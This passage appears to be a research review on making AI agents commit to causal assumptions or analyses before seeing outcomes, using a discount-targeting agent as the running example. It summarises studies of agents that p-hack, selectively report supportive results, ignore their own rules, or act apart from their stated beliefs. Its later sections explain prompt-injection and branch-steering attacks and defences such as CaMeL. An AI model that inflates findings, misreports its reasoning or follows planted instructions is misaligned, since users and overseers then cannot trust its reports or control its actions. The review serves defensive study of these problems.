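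Adding a different secret number to each estimate would hide this only if the agent couldn't work out the estimates from the raw records. Randomly swapping the two groups' labels wouldn't help much, because the group with the discount is mostly inactive under both graphs, so the agent would recognise it. Withholding the renewal records would work better, and the agent could still find out when the company recorded activity and how it decided who got the discount.

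### What could an AI agent not know?

In each of these designs, the judge does not yet know which answer would benefit them. The designs ensure this in different ways, which matters for an agent that has a goal from the start.

| Design | What the judge may already know | What stays hidden until the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Advice experiments | The evidence about the product | Which product pays |
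| Hiring experiment | Which gender they would prefer | Which applicant is which gender |
| Childcare experiment | Which conclusion they hope for | Which method supports it |
| Blind analysis | Which value they expect | Whether a choice moves the result towards it |

An agent whose instructions contain its goal learns its incentive before it sees any evidence, which is the wrong order by the standard of the advice experiments. The other three designs show that this order need not lead to bias, because people can't act on even a firm preference if they don't know which judgement serves it. An agent that knows its goal must therefore not know which causal assumption favours the action it wants.

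Withholding outcomes achieves this only if the agent can't guess them, and the discount agent probably could. If it knows that most discounts went to inactive customers, who tend to leave anyway, it can predict that adjusting for activity will make discounts look better. It can then commit to the confounder graph before seeing any renewal data.

The company could instead hide the goal. It might ask one model to state the causal graph from a description of the records, and give the objective only to a second model that chooses the action. The question may still reveal the goal, however. Asking whether activity confounds the effect of discounts shows that the company is interested in discounts. Asking when staff recorded each of twenty variables and what could have affected each one would reveal less. The company would also have to stop the second model from resending the question until it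 got a graph that suited the objective.

Hiding the goal would not remove a preference that came from training, but the company could disguise the action. A model that training has biased towards sending offers might judge the records more fairly if they referred to "event X" instead of a discount. This would work for questions that depend on dates and procedures. But someone who wants to know whether an email could remind people of a subscription they had forgotten has to tell the model about the email. Causal assumptions often depend on what the variables mean, so a disguise good enough to hide the convenient answer may also remove information the model needs to find the right one. Using a model with different training would avoid losing that information, although it may have biases of its own.

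An agent may also reason in a different order from the one in its written answer. If it settles on an action before writing its assumptions, listing them first in the answer does not make them less biased. The human experiments avoided this problem by controlling what people knew at each moment, and a company would have to do the same with its agent.

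## What happens when AI agents must fix the analysis before seeing outcomes?

Several teams in 2026 tested software that makes an AI agent, or the person using it, settle some part of an analysis before the results are available. The cleanest test comes from He and colleagues, who ran the same language models on randomised experiments with and without this requirement. The other studies changed more than when the analysis was settled, or tested a weaker kind of commitment.

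### Locking each batch before its results appear

The agent built by He and colleagues analyses randomised experiments, such as a trial in which an online shop sends an offer to a randomly chosen half of its customers. Comparing the two groups gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the average effect. The agent reduces the noise by finding facts about each customer's past that predict the outcome, such as the number of orders in the previous 90 days. It writes small programs that compute these facts from a database. Because so many programs are possible, it has to search, and the obvious way is to try one, look at the estimated effect, and try another.

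He and colleagues' method, Lock Before Reveal, divides the participants into ten batches and goes through four steps for each:

1. Propose: the language model suggests four new programs. (In the first round it has only one, written from a description of the database.)
2. Lock: the system fits models that predict outcomes from the programs' results, using only pilot data and earlier batches. It then fixes the programs and the models.
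3. Reveal: the system opens the next batch, which shows who got the treatment and what happened to them. The locked models give each participant a score, and the system never revises it.
4. Reward: the system measures how much each new program would have improved the predictions for that batch. Programs that helped join the pool for later batches.

The average of all the scores is the estimated effect. The score for one participant is

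m₁ − m₀ + A(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − A)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the locked predictions of that person's outcome with and without the treatment, and Y is the actual outcome. A is 1 if the person got the treatment and 0 if not, and e is the probability of treatment, which the experimenter set.

Suppose a customer would spend $12 with the offer and $10 without it, so the true effect is $2. The customer has an even chance of getting the offer, and the models are badly wrong, predicting $20 with it and $5 without it. The score is 15 − 16 = −1 if the customer gets the offer and 15 − 10 = 5 if not, which average to the true effect of 2. Better predictions, of $12 and $11, would give scores of 1 and 3, which also average to 2 but vary less.

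Once the predictions are fixed, only chance decides which of the two scores a customer receives, so the models' errors cancel on average, however large they are. The agent can therefore search earlier batches in any way it likes, because its predictions for the next batch will also be fixed in advance. If the agent could choose its predictions after seeing who got the offer and what they spent, it could pick models whose errors happened to point the same way, and the errors would no longer cancel.

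To measure the damage from searching, He and colleagues removed the treatment effect, so any significant result was a false positive. Eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments.

| How the agent worked | False positives |
|---|---|
| Searched the complete data for ten rounds, then chose which analysis to report | 11.1% |
| Fixed the analysis of each batch before seeing its outcomes | 6.8% |
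| Used only its first analysis, chosen before any results | 7.5% |

The agents' task was to tell a product team whether the effect was significant, so the search seems to have inflated false positives without anyone asking for a positive answer. Fixing the analysis before the agents saw outcomes lowered the false-positive rate to that of an agent that never searched.

Both of the lower rates are still above the 5% that a correct method should give. This may be bad luck, because the 240 experiments used only 60 random treatment assignments in each of four datasets. If all eleven models received the same assignments, an unlucky set would have raised all their rates together. In a larger check with a true effect and 2,000 new assignments, the locked intervals missed that effect about 5% of the time, as they should.

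He and colleagues also took the programs that agents had written under the lock, ran them all on the complete data and reported the most significant result. False positives rose back to between 8.8% and 12.1%, depending on the language model. The lock had therefore worked only because each program had to be in place before the outcomes it would analyse, not because it led agents to write less biased programs. Agents that searched freely had rates of 9.6% to 12.5%, so their choices raised false positives about as much as always reporting the most significant of ten results.

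A simpler safeguard is to search for programs on some of the data and estimate the effect on the rest. When He and colleagues set aside three of the ten batches for searching, the confidence intervals were 2–7% wider than with no adjustment, because losing that data widened them more than the programs found narrowed them. Lock Before Reveal uses every batch for both purposes and made the intervals 13–17% narrower. Most of this gain needed no learning from outcomes, since the first program alone narrowed the intervals by 11% on average, compared with 15% for the full method.

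Of the four possible locks, this one fixes the analysis. Randomisation and the rule against adjusting for later events had already settled the causal assumptions. The method would not carry over to the discount agent's old records, because the formula needs e, the chance that each customer would get the discount, and no experimenter set that chance. Someone would have to estimate it from the factors that influenced which customers the company chose, which requires a causal graph.

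### Five checks on a frozen plan

*CONFIRM* locks the agent's analysis plan in research without randomisation. For a brain-scan study, the plan fixes the quantity to be estimated, the variables to adjust for, the datasets, the number of tests and the standards a result must meet. For example, a plan to test whether the hippocampus is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease commits the agent to adjusting for age, sex, head size, scan site and scanner. Ordinary code then runs the analysis and applies five checks, so no language model decides whether the result is good enough.

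| Check | A claim passes if |
|---|---|
| Search history | It stays significant after correction for every test declared, logged or run |
| Confounding | The plan adjusts for any difference in site, scanner, field strength or software version between the groups |
| Power | The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect |
| Stability | At least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree |
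| Replication | The effect appears in the same direction, and is significant, in separate data |

The strictest reporting standard requires all five checks, and the most lenient requires only the first two. The researchers tested the system on 150 deliberately flawed claims, such as one comparing patients scanned mostly at one site with healthy people scanned mostly at another. *CONFIRM* accepted at most 3% of them under any standard, and none under the strictest. Four rival methods (a fixed statistical rule, a panel of language-model critics, a single language-model judge and a plain significance test) accepted between 23% and 38%.

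This comparison shows the value of the checks but provides very little evidence about the value of freezing the plan, because the researchers had frozen all the plans beforehand and every method judged the same claims. To measure the effect of freezing, they would have had to let some agents revise their plans after seeing results and then apply the same five checks.

Most of the difference came from confounding. The rivals accepted 79–100% of the claims in which scan site was confounded with diagnosis. The language-model judges did so despite having figures that showed this link. Without its confounding check, *CONFIRM*'s strictest standard would have accepted 24 percentage points more of the flawed claims. Removing the correction for the number of tests, the check most closely related to specification searching, made no difference because the other checks caught the same claims.

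The researchers also built each flaw to break a particular requirement, which favours a system designed around those requirements. The advantage disappeared on claims that they labelled using published studies. The strictest standard, the critics' panel and the plain significance test each accepted 2 of 15 claims that the literature did not support.

The strictest standard also withheld 59% of the 51 claims that the literature did support. Of the withheld claims, 87% failed to replicate in the second dataset. Some may be false positives that the original researchers published after a specification search. Others may be real effects that the second dataset was too small or too different to show, and the benchmark provides no way to distinguish the two.

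The confounding check assumes that the four technical variables distort the measurements and are not part of the effect under study. The researchers supplied this causal assumption, and it is reasonable for scanners. A general rule to adjust for anything that differs between the groups would not work for the discount agent. Activity differs between customers with and without the discount under both causal graphs, so an agent following the rule would always treat activity as a confounder, even when it is a mediator.

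When a claim fails, *CONFIRM* lets the agent revise its plan within limits. In the main evaluation, the agent could propose up to five revised plans in each of three rounds. It could add a confounder or refine the outcome, but could not change the question, the expected direction, the datasets or the pass marks, or drop a variable that the original plan had adjusted for. Each revision counts as another test, so after one original test and fifteen revisions, a result for a single brain measure would need a p-value below 0.05/16, or about 0.003. A revision that passes is still exploratory until it holds up in data not used in the search.

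One withheld claim was that healthy older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. It failed because four versions of the software had processed the scans, and the plan had not adjusted for the version, which was related to the participants' age. The agent proposed adding that adjustment. The revised claim passed all five checks and held up in the reserved data, where the original did not.

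Across 215 withheld claims, the results depended on what the agent knew about the failure.

| What the agent received | Revisions that passed all checks | Share of passing revisions tested on reserved data that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the claim had failed | 49 | 7% |
| Its own critique of the analysis | 54 | 9% |
| Which checks had failed and what it had to keep | 70 | 17% |

Even with the full diagnosis, most revisions that passed the first time failed on the reserved data. Small reserved samples may explain some of these failures, since only 25% of the claims that had passed without any revision passed again on that data, and many of the others failed for lack of statistical power. But a company that skipped the check on reserved data would rely on many findings that do not hold up. The limits did keep out the flawed claims. An agent tried 10,716 revisions of them in a much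 longer search, and none passed.

*CONFIRM* can also audit another agent's finished work, but only if someone fixed and dated the plan beforehand. Few research agents seem to leave good enough records for this. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

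### A decision rule in one sentence

A company may be able to make an agent more careful without special software, by adding one sentence to its prompt. Liu (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. It built a forecasting model and then judged whether the model would beat the historical average in later months. Nothing predicted returns in 110 of the datasets, and one predictor explained 1% of the variation in returns in another 80.

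The added sentence was an instruction to report success only if the agent would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, "taking into account every specification you evaluated".

| Agent | False positives without the sentence | False positives with it | Real predictors detected without it | Real predictors detected with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
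| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rare real predictors are. If one dataset in ten contained a predictor of this strength, about 19% of Opus's positive verdicts would be correct without the sentence and about 63% with it. The sentence would remove nearly all of Sol's errors and nearly all of its discoveries.

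An agent that demands stronger evidence will inevitably detect fewer real predictors. Liu estimated that a conventional test about as strict as Opus had become would detect 39% of them. Opus detected 45%, so it seems to have lost no more than it had to. A conventional test with a 1% false-positive rate would detect about 25%, well above the figures for Sol and Terra. These two agents overreacted, but a user who looked only at their false positives would not notice.

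The sentence sets a decision rule, but nothing enforces it. The agents still chose which test to use and how to account for their search, and they could have ignored the instruction, as Claude Code often ignored its own rules when told to select supportive results. Liu's agents had no competing instruction, but the wording of the prompt still swayed them easily. On a separate set of simulated returns, Opus gave positive verdicts 32% of the time when the prompt described success as very unlikely, and 61% when it mentioned earlier research that had found a real signal. Liu did not test a prompt that contained both that kind of encouragement and the 5% rule.

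A firmer option is to replace the agent's verdict with a fixed statistical test. Liu applied one to the agents' forecasts for 360 later months that they had not seen. This kept false positives to 5% or less and detected 25–28% of the real predictors. That is better than Sol and Terra did with the sentence, but much worse than Opus did.

### Testing on data that do not exist yet

An analysis fixed in advance is easiest to trust when the agent could not have seen the data. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that look for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as a tendency to draw orange cats when asked for cats in kitchens. These systems tend to generalise from a few striking examples. On average, between 40% and 95% of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the method.

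Madras and colleagues then split each system's queries in half. The system could search freely with the first half, but then had to submit a list of candidate patterns, which a statistical procedure tested on new queries. The procedure requires stronger evidence for longer lists. Testing the patterns this way cut the share of false ones to around the 10% target, but the systems found 36% fewer true patterns on average with the same number of queries. As in Liu's experiment, the systems became more reliable but found less, though here the loss comes partly from using half the queries for confirmation.

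Fresh queries cost little, but researchers increasingly use language models as measuring instruments, labeling texts with them and then running statistical tests on the labels. Preregistration offers little protection here, because a researcher can try dozens of prompts on an existing model, keep the one that gives the desired answer, and only then register it.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering an analysis before the model it will use is released. The researcher chooses the prompts and settings using current models, registers them with a list of eligible model families, and runs the analysis on the first new model released from those families. With four companies on the list, the average wait would have been about two weeks.

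Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which is about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. When a combination gave a false result on one model, they repeated it on the next, and the false result disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diets (73%). They also preregistered their own experiment. On the first eligible model released after that, 6 of the 7 false results from the previous model disappeared.

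The diet figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the false results seem to have been luck. Thomas and colleagues counted a result as false if the model chose the second day for at least 53% of 100 diaries. A model that guessed at random would reach that about 31% of the time, and a standard 5% test would require 59%. In their published results, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model, prompt and settings (24%) reached 53%, and only two reached 59%. When a prompt and its settings reached 53% on one model, they did so again on the next model 27% of the time, which is hardly more than the 24% for all combinations.

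The peer reviews give some evidence that certain prompts push models in one direction. About 12% of all the combinations gave a false result, but combinations that had just given one did so again 26% of the time. Even then, the next model usually blocked the false result. These results mainly show that a fresh model removes lucky results, which is what preregistration is for, but not that it would stop a prompt that misleads every model in the same way.

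Thomas and colleagues' protocol commits the researcher, rather than an agent, to a fixed analysis, including the rule for choosing the model. A company could apply the same idea by having its discount agent fix an analysis of next month's renewals before they happen. This would be simpler than hiding existing records.

### Has anyone locked the causal assumptions?

None of these studies asked an agent to commit to its own causal assumptions.

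| Study | What it locks | Where any causal assumptions come from |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | The analysis | Randomisation and a rule about dates |
| *CONFIRM* | The analysis and the decision rule | Mostly the designers' list of technical variables |
| Liu | The decision rule, stated but not enforced | Forecasting does not need any |
| Madras and colleagues | The analysis and the decision rule | Researchers can query the model directly |
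| Thomas and colleagues | The analysis, including how to choose the model | The test does not examine them |

A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which agents lock their causal assumptions, choose actions, and then face the consequences, though one may exist. Such an experiment would answer the main question. *CONFIRM* comes closest, because its agent lists the variables to adjust for before any results are available. But the agent does not have to justify each choice, and it reports a finding rather than taking an action.

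*AgentCBO* comes closest to requiring agents to fix their analysis before seeing outcomes. Every five steps, the system may propose a new causal graph. Its Commit Gate rejects the graph if confidence is too low, or if the graph contains no variable that the system could change to affect the outcome. The gate requires more confidence when the proposal would substantially change the part of the graph that leads to the outcome.

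The researchers tested the gate by switching off another safeguard, starting from a valid graph, and submitting a deliberately corrupted replacement. The corrupted graph did no damage with the gate on, but with it off the final outcome was worse in all ten runs, by an average of 0.14 on a measure the system normally reduces to about 5.2. The gate therefore protected good assumptions from one bad change, although the average loss without it was small and the confidence interval only just excluded zero.

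This is weaker evidence about motivated reasoning, because the researchers wrote the corrupted graph themselves, so no agent had distorted it to favour its preferred action. They also didn't compare their system with a version in which the language model sees the results of the actions before revising the graph, so we don't know how much withholding those results helps.

Other agents keep their causal models open to revision. *CauProphet* revises its beliefs as observations arrive, and predicted outcomes correctly 28.6% of the time, against 21.3% for a baseline agent. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks each proposed action against a causal model and revises any whose predicted effects conflict. It then compares its prediction with what happened and uses the difference in the next decision. Both systems are designed to learn quickly,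 and an agent with no stake in the answer may have little reason to slow its learning by fixing its model in advance.

Telling an agent to commit is unlikely to substitute for locking its analysis before it sees the outcomes. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), researchers interrupted agents partway through a task and told them to settle on a reasoning strategy. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of agents given filler text of the same length. The experiment did not concern causal assumptions or biased agents, but an instruction to commit withholds no information, and the lock used by He and colleagues worked because agents could not see the outcomes until their analysis was fixed.

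The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could simulate many companies like the one with the discount, making activity a confounder in some and a mediator in others, and reward the agents for sending offers. Some agents would read how each company had collected its records, commit to a causal graph, and only then see who renewed. Others would see everything at once. Because the researchers would know each company's true graph and the true effect of its discount, they could count how often each group chose the wrong graph and how often that mistake led to an offer that lost customers.

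## Does a locked causal model protect an agent from exploitation?

An agent that has locked its causal assumptions can still go wrong if someone feeds it false information, if its planner searches a flawed model for actions that only look good, or if it acts on assumptions other than the ones it wrote down. Most of the research on these problems does not involve causal graphs, but it suggests that a lock gives some protection against outsiders and does nothing to stop the planner from finding bad actions that look good. A lock also helps little if the agent doesn't act on the assumptions it wrote down.

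### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

Agents read emails, web pages and documents that strangers can write. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in such text for the agent to follow. One family of defences makes the agent choose its actions before it reads any of this text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version called plan-then-execute. If a user wants to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent first writes a two-step plan to read the calendar and then email the boss. Nothing in the calendar can make it add a third step or email someone else, though a planted entry could still change what the email says.

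*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which replaces the list with a program. One language model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes the program, which may contain branches. A second model reads the untrusted text and supplies values to the program, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and can also enforce rules about where data may go. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains that untrusted text may affect which planned branch the program takes, but cannot add a new one. This guarantee holds even if neither model recognises an attack.

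This protection does not automatically extend to teams of agents, because text that one agent treats as untrusted can reach the next agent as part of its instructions. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when it protected each agent separately. None succeeded when the agents also kept untrusted text separate from the instructions they gave each other.

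These defences lock the plan, including how the agent will respond to what it reads. Suppose the discount agent writes a program that looks up when the company recorded activity, adjusts for activity if that was before the offer, and sends the discount if the estimate is at least 3 points. If a software supplier falsely claims that activity was recorded first, the agent won't email the customer list to the supplier, because no branch of the program does that. But the false claim can still make the program adjust for activity, and the agent then sends the harmful discount.

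Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this weakness branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system that also restricts how the agent chooses between branches and what details it can put into each action. The system leaves some gaps, including harmful effects that do not show up in the requests it can inspect.

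False information also differs from a hidden command. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that an agent has to read data to decide anything, so an outsider can sway its judgement even if it never mistakes data for an instruction. The paper proposes that decisions should depend only on content relevant to the task. That standard would not exclude the supplier's claim, because the agent needs to know the date on which the company recorded activity.

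Locking the causal assumption before the agent reads the claim would stop the claim from changing it, but would also block a true correction. The company needs a rule about which sources may settle a causal assumption, such as its own database logs but not a supplier's brochure. Even that rule fails if a manager pastes the brochure into the agent's instructions, because the agent then reads the claim before it commits to anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note the same limit for plan-then-execute, which does not protect against injections in the user's own prompt.

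### How many tasks a fixed plan costs

*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival defence, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as banking and email. It reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The rival defence, which lets the agent choose each step after seeing the last result, completed 59.

The rules about data seem to cause much of the drop in completed tasks. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent that always planned first. Without data rules, it completed 53% of tasks, and 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. Adding the rules stopped those four attacks but cut task completion to 29%. The software rejected about half of the agent's plans, typically because they passed untrusted text to a sensitive action.

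Some of these losses may shrink, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their version of CaMeL lost less with stronger models. The agent can also plan as it goes, while software checks each program the agent writes against set rules before running it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reports that agents working this way completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL did. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found no significant loss in task performance with a similar method.

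Planning everything in advance is hardest when the agent can't predict what it will find. Foerster and colleagues applied the method to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and the agents retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The discount decision needs only a few branches, so a fixed plan should reduce performance much less.

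### A planner that searches a flawed model

Model exploitation needs no outsider. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it by comparing two transition models, which give the probability of each outcome for each action in each situation. Call the true one T and the agent's one T′. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J_T(π) is the total reward it would earn on average if T were correct, with later rewards counting for less. The two models are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ for which

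J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In other words, the agent's model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. For example, sending the discount to everyone beats sending it to nobody under one of the discount agent's two graphs, but loses under the other. A model can be exploitable even if it is right about whether each action helps. Suppose the discount really adds 5 points to renewal among both active and inactive customers, but the agent's model predicts 4 points for active customers and 6 for inactive ones.

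| | Extra renewals in reality | Extra renewals predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Send to 60 active customers | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Send to 50 inactive customers | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The paper's main result is that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the agent can vary its policy continuously. Two models avoid them only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If the direction of change that improves the policy fastest differs between the two models, some small change raises the predicted reward and lowers the true reward. If that direction is the same for every policy, the models must rank all policies the same way.

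Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem. A short list of approved actions leaves fewer pairs to get wrong, but the paper found no general condition that guarantees safety even then. (All these results assume a finite number of situations and actions.)

A reversal can be trivial, like the half a renewal in the table. The paper therefore also asks when both models could favour opposite policies by more than some margin ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the two models' probabilities for any outcome of a single step differ by at most δ, this cannot happen as long as the agent's effective planning horizon is no longer than

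H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps if δ is 1% and about 33 steps if δ is 0.1%. Planning three times as far ahead therefore takes a model about ten times as accurate.

Locking the causal model T′ stops the agent from switching to a more convenient one, but it also preserves any errors in how T′ ranks policies. The optimizer's curse still applies, so the policy that scores highest under T′ tends to be one whose score is too high.

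### When searching harder makes things worse

A planner may never find the policies that its model overrates. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested how often planners do find them, using simulated robots. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it.) Each robot started from a policy copied from recorded behaviour. At every step, the planner generated 256 random variations on the copied plan and rated them with a scorer. The scorer was a small network trained on judgements about which of two clips showed better behaviour. The planner then averaged the variations, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Harder search put more of the weight on the top few.

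The scorer stayed fixed while the robot acted, so Bakshi and Bose had in effect locked it. The table gives the average true return, the reward the robot actually earned.

| Task and labels used to train the scorer | Copied policy, no search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
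| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With the scorer trained on human labels, hard search failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, with the robot pulling about 10 cm short of the handle. The copied policy opened the drawer in all 10 of its runs. Hard search did help on one task, opening a window, so a flawed scorer does not always lead to exploitation.

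Developers normally test a scorer on comparisons held out of its training data, but high accuracy on this test did not mean that a scorer worked well for planning. The human-label scorer got 97% of the held-out comparisons right, the best result in the study, and was the worst one to plan with. The drawer scorer trained on 500 simulated labels got 88% right, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns across the planner's own candidate plans. Held-out comparisons test a scorer on the kind of behaviour in its training data, whereas a planner uses it to rank plans that may look quite different.

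Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on the harm a scorer's errors could do. If the errors have standard deviation σ across N candidate plans, and the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best k, the true gain can fall short of the predicted gain by up to σ√(N/k − 1). With 256 candidates, the maximum shortfall is σ if the planner averages the top 128 and about 16σ if it picks only the best one. A company could therefore limit the damage by making its agent search less hard, but not by locking the model.

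This evidence applies only partly to causal models. The planner used the true simulator to predict how the robot would move, so the flawed component was mainly the model of what counts as success. Bakshi and Bose also replaced the simulator with a learned model of movement on two tasks. With a perfect scorer, hard search still beat the copied policy (688 against 412 for running, and 1,013 against 898 for the drawer), so errors about cause and effect did limited damage there. A wrong causal graph could do much more damage, since it can reverse the sign of an effect.

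### Why forbidding corrections can make it worse

The most effective fix in Bakshi and Bose's study was to label clips of the planner's own behaviour. When they used half of their 500 labels this way, the drawer score under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Those clips did not exist until the planner had begun searching, so a rule that locked the scorer before any planning would have ruled out this fix.

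Trying an overrated action can also expose the model's error, if the agent is allowed to learn from the result. An agent with a permanently locked model will keep choosing that action. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, describe this problem in autonomous driving, where experience of overrated manoeuvres corrects the model. In their simulations, the system used its own driving to update its predictions of movement, reward and collision risk. Every type of collision was less common when the system updated all three than when it updated movement alone.

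Corrections can also go wrong, depending on who makes them and what they are asked to judge. Bakshi and Bose had a person rank 100 pairs of the planner's candidate plans and used the rankings to set how hard the planner searched. When the rankings came from the person who had labelled the scorer's training data, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings it opened in all 10, probably because that person did not share the scorer's mistakes.

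*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a model that lets an agent walk through the walls of a maze. A person asked which of two imagined routes is better may reinforce this error by choosing the one through the wall because it is shorter. The same person would reject that route if asked which is more realistic. In tests on mazes, 1,600 judgements of realism raised the share of moves that the model predicted correctly from 84–88% to 94–97%. The paper did not test whether a planner then exploited the model less.

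The discount agent should likewise revise its graph because renewals differed from its predictions, and not because the revised graph would recommend more discounts.

### Does the agent act on what it wrote?

Everything so far assumes that the agent acts on its stated assumptions. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an agent's action departs from its beliefs. The gap is the expected value of the best action minus that of the action the agent took, both calculated under the agent's beliefs. If the discount agent gives the mediator graph an 80% probability, sending the discount has an expected effect of 0.8 × (−25) + 0.2 × 5 = −19 points, so sending it would leave a gap of 19 points.

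Okcu and colleagues studied one fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a nine-by-nine grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move, which showed which action it favoured at each stage. In the median decision, the favoured move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the text contained an explicit commitment to a move. In all but one, the preference had settled before that statement, typically by about 500 tokens (words or parts of words).

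An agent that writes its causal assumptions near the end of its reasoning may therefore have already chosen an action. But the first half of its reasoning may have given it a sound basis for that choice, and it may have used the rest to check it. Having chosen early doesn't alone make the later text the kind of rationalisation that models produced after training had given them a particular tendency.

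The written reasoning affected what the model did. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second-favourite move was correct, the model always switched to that move if it had given its favourite a probability below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. Assumptions written early could therefore influence the action more than assumptions written after the model has formed a strong preference, although nobody has tested this with causal assumptions.

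However, correct beliefs did not always lead to sensible actions. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen. The accuracy of its reports about its surroundings changed in only 14 of the 682 cases where its favoured move changed. Reasoning did narrow the average belief-action gap from 0.47 to 0.27, in the study's own units. These figures are rough because Okcu and colleagues had to infer how much the model valued each position, and the inferred values predicted only 45% of its moves in new situations.

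Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed tests that don't require knowing what an agent values. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate session, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability really guides the decision, two things should follow:

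- Once the stated probability is known, the decision should provide no further information about whether the patient has the condition. If it does, the model used information that its stated probability left out.
- As the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards decisions that make more sense if the patient has the condition.

Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on four medical tasks with four model set-ups: GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations failed the first test, though mostly by small margins. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a weaker version and one failed.

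A company could adapt these tests by giving its agent many simulated businesses and asking separately for the probability that activity is a confounder and for a decision about the discount. This would show whether the agent's written assumptions are related to its actions. It would not reveal motivated reasoning, because an agent that decides to send the discount and then reports a high probability for the confounder graph would look consistent. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting.

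The company could also close the gap by having ordinary code choose the action. The agent would commit to a graph, and the code would use it to calculate the effect of the discount and apply the 3-point threshold. The written assumptions would then determine the action, so an agent whose training favours discounts could bring one about only by writing down the graph that supports it.

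## What does a lock cost when the assumptions are wrong?

When ordinary code turns an agent's written assumptions into an action, any mistake in those assumptions carries over into the action. A lock makes this worse because it stops the agent from correcting the mistake once it learns more. The size of the loss depends on how the agent would have used what it learned. Decision theory gives a definite answer for an agent that reasons perfectly.

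### Why an ideal reasoner needs no lock

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner never expects to lose by looking at free information before deciding. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

The proof is short. Suppose an agent must choose an action a, and its payoff u(a, s) depends on an unknown state of the world s. The agent can choose now, or it can first make an observation e. The best it can expect in each case is

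- choosing now: maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)
- observing first: Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s)

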